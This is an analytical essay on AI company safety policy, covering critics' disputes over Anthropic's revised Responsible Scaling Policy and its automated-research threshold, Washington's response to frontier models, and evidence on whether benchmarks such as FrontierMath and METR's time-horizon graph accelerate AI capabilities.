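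Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. One early result fits this view. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters. The target was to match or beat everything that participants in the company's bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) could find together, and Anthropic judged the comparison itself. A company that publishes only achievable goals may also leave out the protections that matter most.

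### The charge of a broken promise

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward. They replied that the RSP was an explicit commitment, unlike any vague earlier promise, and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

Another critic accepted that people had expected the policy to change, but said they had expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the end of the if-then structure. Some had made career decisions based on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Another commenter complained that few people mentioned Anthropic's leaders' financial interest in the decision.

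Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would pause alone. But he points out that his own writing on if-then commitments generally discussed escape clauses and relied on regulation to make the idea work. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had been consistent with him, and says his complaint is about what other employees said. Karnofsky also says that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change, and that he has seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

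Anthropic never used the escape clause, which weakens it as a defence. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the policy because it thought this was likely to happen. Karnofsky argued that waiting would have left staff with two incompatible plans, and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have encouraged rivals to lower their own standards. These are good reasons to make the change early if Anthropic was going to make it at all, but they are not an answer to the people who had relied on the promise.

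Habryka objects more generally that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. This is true of every voluntary policy, including the new one.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it wouldn't honour. But they thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They didn't expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

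On this evidence, a threshold can get a company to adopt safeguards that are feasible for it, but the company may drop a voluntary promise to stop before it has to keep it. The RSP was also supposed to help produce the laws that would replace it. By February 2026 it had helped produce laws about publishing frameworks, but nothing in them would make a company stop at a particular capability.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

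Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. Under this version, the company commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
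- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

In the case between these two, a close race that includes one careless rival, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. This is also the most likely case, since Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

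"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply the effective scale of training by

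3 × 3 = 9

Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one, so the yearly increase would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The July revision made clear that AI can speed up research a great deal without meeting this condition. Suppose other sources of progress dried up, so that without AI's help the yearly increase would fall from ninefold to threefold. If AI brought it back to ninefold, it would have doubled the pace, because a ninefold increase equals two threefold increases (3 × 3 = 9). But overall progress would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. This reasoning is sound, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic's models were already close to the threshold.

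METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with access to the private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) quoted the filing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in METR's study of Anthropic and saw only the public version.

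Outsiders can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it is a problem for any threshold based on research speed, because the best evidence of danger can also be a trade secret.

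On November 30, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had slowed down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

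Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most about 8%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by a third to a half.

Anthropic slowed down at about the time its models approached an important threshold, but nobody at the company has said that the threshold triggered the delay, so this is not clear evidence that the old if-then commitment worked. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and said that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei calls the six-week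 delay "very substantial" in such a close race, so Karnofsky may have been too pessimistic in doubting that any company would slow down on its own. The delay is still very short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought a pause for stronger security might take.

### What moved Washington

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow. It said that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. The company had hoped that concern would grow as models crossed capability thresholds, but concluded that this was not happening "organically".

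Federal policy changed considerably over the following months. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. By the end of June, President Trump had signed the order setting up voluntary national security assessments, and the Commerce Department had demanded export licences for Mythos and Fable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says its Accord on Super Intelligence supported something close to Amodei's own proposal that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

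The export letter is the clearest evidence of what worried officials. The two accounts of why the department sent it cite weak safeguards and hacking abilities, and neither mentions a benchmark score. People could understand the danger without a scale, because a model that can break into computer systems would alarm even someone with no opinion about superintelligence. The later measures have several possible causes, including that summer's incidents and Amodei's September call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

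Washington's response therefore supports half of the political case for conditional rules, since officials who had shown little interest in safety acted once a model had an ability that frightened them. But they had not agreed beforehand what to do, so they improvised with a letter to one company. A developer that saw this might be less open about what its next model can do. A rule that covered every developer from the start would give companies less reason to hide their results, although complying with it would still be a burden.

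### Scores, demonstrations and incidents

Richard Ngo's 2024 thread on safety evaluations had suggested that events would go roughly this way. His criteria were that an evaluation should measure something researchers can study rigorously, be informative over a wide range of ability and not only near one cut-off, concern a clearly worrying ability, and motivate a useful response. He often saw proposals that failed all four. He expected model releases, demonstrations and "warning shots" (alarming incidents short of catastrophe) to drive action much better than evaluations would.

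Anthropic's biology tests easily met the third criterion, since almost everyone fears biological weapons, but they did badly on the first because their results were so ambiguous. Hacking tests did better on the first, since an outsider can check whether an attack on a computer system works without a long laboratory trial.

Ngo thought that tests of automated AI research would worry only people who already believed in catastrophic risk from AI, but that may be changing. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the company had already raised the subject with investors. Neither fact shows that the subject worried legislators.

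Demonstrations and evaluations are also less separate than the comparison suggests. Somebody usually has to look for an ability before anyone can demonstrate it, and careful testing is one way to find it. After a demonstration alarms officials, they still need a way to decide which other models are equally dangerous, and an evaluation that attracted no attention when it came out could then be useful. Relying on incidents also means waiting for something to go wrong, and by then it may be too late.

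There is good reason to doubt that officials could accurately say which result would change their minds, although asking them, as the reply to Steiner suggested, would be more direct. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds, employed experts to test for them and had a strong interest in knowing how it would respond, yet it misjudged how clear the results would be and what it would be willing to do. An official who spends ten minutes on a hypothetical question will probably do worse. Officials may also say that a dangerous result would persuade them because that answer sounds reasonable.

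The answers could still be useful if the officials gave them publicly. If a senator had said that a successful AI attack on a power company's network would justify mandatory testing, and then refused to support testing after such an attack, the senator would have to explain why. The biosecurity experts would likewise have to explain ignoring their own conditional forecasts. The senator might have a good explanation, but the argument would then be about whether that particular attack justified mandatory testing.

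### Karnofsky and Habryka on which approach has gained more ground

After Anthropic released version 3.0, Habryka claimed that politicians had shown much less appetite for conditional regulation than for direct regulation or compute thresholds. Karnofsky had seen the opposite. They disagree partly about how to count the same few years of legislation.

Habryka's main examples of direct regulation were SB 1047's liability provisions, the data-centre moratoriums that Senator Bernie Sanders and others had advocated, and licensing schemes. He also included the EU AI Act, because it affects companies as soon as it takes effect and imposes requirements on every frontier developer, whatever their models can do. But he said he had not heard any credible proposal for connecting a capability test to government action, and that people he knew in policy hadn't worked out how to begin.

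Karnofsky pointed to SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which both have significant elements of the approach the RSP promoted, in which a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, adopts suitable safeguards and gives some account of what it has done. He also credited that approach with a large effect on how companies behave. He did not count compute thresholds as a success for the other side, because legislators had used them to decide who must report, not to limit the size of training runs.

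| Law or proposal | How Habryka counts it | How Karnofsky counts it |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules | Direct: the AI Act burdens frontier developers at once | Partly RSP-style: the Code of Practice requires testing and safeguards |
| SB 53 | Not among his examples | Partly RSP-style |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Direct: it would have made developers liable | Not among his examples |
| Data-centre moratoriums | Direct: they would slow AI, whatever their supporters' motives | Would not count if the main aim is something else |

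Habryka classifies a law by when its obligations begin, while Karnofsky looks at what it requires developers to do and what its drafters meant to achieve. The European rules fit both descriptions. The stricter ones apply once a developer's training run is large enough, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous, and the obligations they impose closely resemble an RSP.

Karnofsky had written that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause in certain circumstances. One commenter thought he was underrating his own side's success, and replied that the Code does require this, since it lets a company proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. On paper that is a conditional pause, but its strictness will depend on the EU's AI Office.

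Karnofsky also objected that Habryka was comparing a broad category with a narrow one. Habryka's direct regulation included almost anything that might slow AI, from tariffs to audits, whereas conditional regulation meant only RSPs and laws based on them. Karnofsky thought that if only laws written specifically for each purpose counted, RSP-style policy had made some progress and deliberate attempts to slow AI had made none. He expected RSP-style policy to come out ahead in a broad comparison too.

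Habryka preferred to compare results with the effort behind them. He believed that far more talent and money had gone into evaluations and RSPs than into direct regulation, so even modest results from regulation would look good. He rated its progress as not great but not terrible, and was not surprised that few concrete measures had passed, since support takes time to build. He thought political support for slowing AI was about where he had expected it to be in 2023, or slightly better. But how much effort went into evaluations and RSPs is uncertain. When Karnofsky challenged his claim that most of Anthropic's safety work revolved around the RSP, Habryka lowered his estimate to between 15% and 20%.

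By a strict standard, neither approach had won. None of the enacted laws that Karnofsky and Habryka named has an automatic capability trigger or limits how fast companies may improve their models. The laws mostly require large developers to assess risks and publish what they plan to do about them. Karnofsky can fairly credit the RSP for this requirement, and Habryka can fairly object that it lacks the trigger that was supposed to make RSPs acceptable to sceptics.

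Amodei's November outline for federal legislation would be just as hard to classify, because Karnofsky and Habryka could each add it to his own list if Congress passed it. Lotz reports that it includes risk assessments, testing and audits, which fit Karnofsky's description. It also includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress modelled those limits on Anthropic's waiting period, they would apply to every model that advances the frontier, including one that had passed all its safety tests. The outline still stops well short of what Habryka wants, because Amodei regards a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

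## Do benchmarks speed up the capabilities they measure?

A benchmark can help developers even if no government acts on it, which was the worry behind Steiner's question. If it does, people who build such tests to improve safety may lose some of the time they hoped to gain.

### What developers can do with a benchmark

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This requires a task, software for the model to work in and a grader that produces a score, and a benchmark for AI agents contains all three. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL Environment Hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025) reports that Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect considers a training environment to have the same structure as an evaluation. An evaluation becomes training once someone uses its score as the reward in a training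 loop.

How much a benchmark helps developers improve the capability it measures depends on what its builder releases. If the tasks and answers are public, a developer can train on them. It can also test hundreds of small experimental models on them and keep the changes that raise the score. The second use is harder to detect because it puts no test answers into the training data.

If the benchmark's builder keeps the tasks hidden and runs the test itself, the developer may get only one score for each finished model. That score might reveal a weakness in mathematics, but it doesn't help the developer choose among a hundred small changes. The developer can still write similar tasks from the published description and samples.

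Published benchmark scores matter mostly because they influence people who never see the tasks. Guthmann (2026) asked in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* whether benchmarks do more good than harm. Michael Dickens replied that faster AI development was by far the biggest drawback. Dickens thought that benchmarks attract investment by making progress more obvious, and that they help companies learn how to build stronger systems. Another commenter added that companies compete for the top score.

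Companies advertise their benchmark scores. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with near-perfect results on several benchmarks and later lists dozens of scores beside those of rival models. Such scores may help customers see a use for the product and give investors a reason to fund the next one.

Faster progress on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean faster progress overall. A company that moves ten engineers to a benchmarked skill has ten fewer for everything else. New investment is more worrying because it can pay for progress on many skills at once.

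### Cotra's survey

Cotra expected better measurements to bring superhuman AI sooner. She still wanted to fund them because she thought the harm was smaller than the benefits of convincing people that AI was advancing quickly (if it was) and tying safeguards to measured abilities. In 2023, before Open Philanthropy published its call for harder benchmarks and a companion call on real-world impacts, she asked 47 relatively senior people working full-time on reducing existential risk from AI whether the plan was a good idea.

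She wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each take a risky action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it's harmful.

Thirty people replied. Leaving aside whether Cotra could do something better with her time, 11 rated the plan positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none rated it negative. But 11 of the 30 respondents said their first instinct was that they were torn or that it was complicated.

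Soares was one of the four with no idea. His written objection was that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad results. Habryka leaned positive, though he later became a leading critic of the effort spent on evaluations. He said his answer depended on how much advanced agent research the money would support. Spending $5 million to train leading models on many games seemed bad to him, but he thought projects costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance.

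One critic said an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra was a senior official at a major funder of the field, chose the respondents herself, and opened her request by saying she wanted to launch the project. The survey was not anonymous, so respondents who might later want a grant had a reason to be polite. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was a respondent, although she had made his organization's evaluation team ineligible for the grants.

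The low response rate alone can't explain the result. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 would still have favoured it. But the result could still be misleading if Cotra chose an unrepresentative group or if some respondents held back their doubts. The survey is reasonable evidence that she was not acting against the wishes of the people she asked, but much weaker evidence that the benchmarks would do more good than harm.

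### Why some acceleration might be acceptable

That summer, Christiano had argued that sharing information about AI agents was worthwhile even if it increased investment. He thought people outside AI companies would learn more from it than developers, who already knew their models well. His wild guess was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

He also thought that the cost was smaller than it looked. Speeding up agents in 2023 would use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later, so some of the lost time would come back when AI was more powerful and safety work was more productive. If one day of acceleration gives back *g* days later, and each of those is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net loss is

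1 − *gv*

Christiano guessed that *g* was about 0.5. If *v* is 2, roughly his figure for technical safety work, the loss is zero. But he was sympathetic to values of *g* from 0 to 0.9. With *v* still at 2, a *g* of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.6 of a day, and a *g* of 0.9 gives a gain of 0.8 of a day.

His estimate was for a field that still attracted little investment, and he expected less time to be recovered later where investment was already high. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The argument is therefore weaker for a new agent benchmark now than it was in 2023.

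### Grants to researchers who build agents

Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. It gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. Graham Neubig, who led that project, was a co-founder of All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source software agent called OpenDevin.

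The two grants came to about $1.6 million, or 6% of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy awarded under the call. Critics objected that a funder worried about AI risk was paying people who were advancing AI capabilities. The problem is partly inherent in the work, because a benchmark builder often needs a capable agent to show what current models can do. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy acknowledged this when the calls opened, but expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

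The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that funders can reasonably pay someone for the useful part of their work, particularly when the result is as easy to judge as a benchmark. Such a grant might subsidize the harmful part, but it might also draw the recipient's attention away from it. He was still mildly sceptical of these grants, mainly because he suspected the benchmarks would be underwhelming. Neither the sums nor the recipients' other jobs show that the grants made agents improve faster.

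### Who could see FrontierMath

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't explain what OpenAI could see.

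In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finishing that set, so it could not have used the set to check the 25% score that OpenAI had reported for o3.

The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many didn't know. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organization should have pushed harder to be open with them.

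Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. That agreement would still have allowed OpenAI to use them to compare experimental models, which some critics feared most. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the planned holdout set was not really hidden, because OpenAI would still have the problem statements. A company with those could pay mathematicians to solve them.

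Epoch AI later kept some problems entirely to itself. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, but not the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problems but lacked the solutions to 53, so Romer's objection still applied there.

### Did access help OpenAI?

If OpenAI's models had memorized answers, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI checked this for two models:

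| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on held-out and non-held-out problems showed no statistically significant differences, but the test was not very precise. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for its advantage on the non-held-out problems runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which could hide an advantage. Running another company's models on both sets would help to show whether they are easier.

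Even a perfect result would not rule out acceleration. If OpenAI had used the problems to find better training methods, its models would have improved at mathematics in general and scored higher on both sets.

Scores from other companies are more informative. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives these scores on the new Tier 4:

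| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so Tier 4 is now saturated. Scores from the first version are not directly comparable, because some of the increase since then comes from correcting the problems. Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's private set, yet Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer could do well without the problems. Having them might still have saved OpenAI some time.

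Progress in mathematics also extends well beyond FrontierMath. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems in October. Astra solved seven and a more expensive system built on it solved nine, each two more than in the previous round. So the gains came from more than familiarity with one benchmark, though training aimed at FrontierMath could have contributed to them.

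Epoch AI has since changed how it handles ownership. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, that Epoch AI owns alone. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Unsolved problems have no known answers to leak, and solving one adds to human knowledge. But a program that can check any number of attempts is also well suited to training, so the sale could help OpenAI more than a list of old answers would.

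### A graph that investors read

METR's time horizon metric could speed up progress even if no developer sees its tasks. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR's measurements in its January 2026 essay *2026* and called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on".

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who made one of METR's tasks, argues that the graph both predicts and causes progress. It compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called that law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. The essay concludes that the graph probably increases existential risk, but concedes that it also seems to inform governments.

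A commenter replied that METR published the graph only in March 2025, too late to affect the earlier models on it. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at only about threefold a year, and links the more recent tenfold pace to spending on reinforcement learning. The faster growth began before METR published the graph, so the graph can't have started it, though it could have encouraged companies and investors to continue it.

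Nobody in this exchange identified an investment that depended on the graph. *How to game the METR plot* reports a suspicion that the graph influenced large investment decisions but acknowledges that its author had no first-hand knowledge of them. Sequoia's essay shows that investors use the graph to justify enthusiasm they may have had anyway. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore makes acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show that any benchmark sped up progress in the area it measures.

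### Would developers build the tests anyway?

Defenders of public benchmarks usually argue that developers already have plenty of tests. The launch page for Astra includes OpenAI's own tests of database work, data science, design and medicinal chemistry. Open Philanthropy's $25 million was also 2.5% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly considered spending on training environments in one year. If a company would have built a similar test within three months, a public one can speed up that part of its work by at most three months.

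This reply is fairly strong for training tasks, which companies can write or buy, but weaker for published scores, because companies can't produce a trusted comparison with their rivals by themselves. OpenAI also evidently thought an outside organization could provide something useful, since it paid Epoch AI for hard mathematics problems and then commissioned harder ones.

Safety researchers can reduce the problem further by testing abilities that would win companies few customers, such as planning a biological attack. Jonathan Uesato, who answered Cotra's survey, was more confident about dangerous-capability tests than general ones, partly because they do less to advance AI overall. Open Philanthropy moved in this direction in 2025, saying it preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general skills that might lead to them.

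Hacking is less clear-cut, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the same page, OpenAI says Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it presented the ability as both an achievement and a danger.

The defence is weakest for automated AI research. Open Philanthropy put this ability first on its list of dangerous capabilities to test, but noted that developers have strong economic incentives to improve it because it would speed up their other work. Steiner asked about this kind of test. Keeping the tasks hidden and giving the scores only to regulators would make such a test less useful to developers and investors, but outsiders could no longer use the scores to check forecasts.
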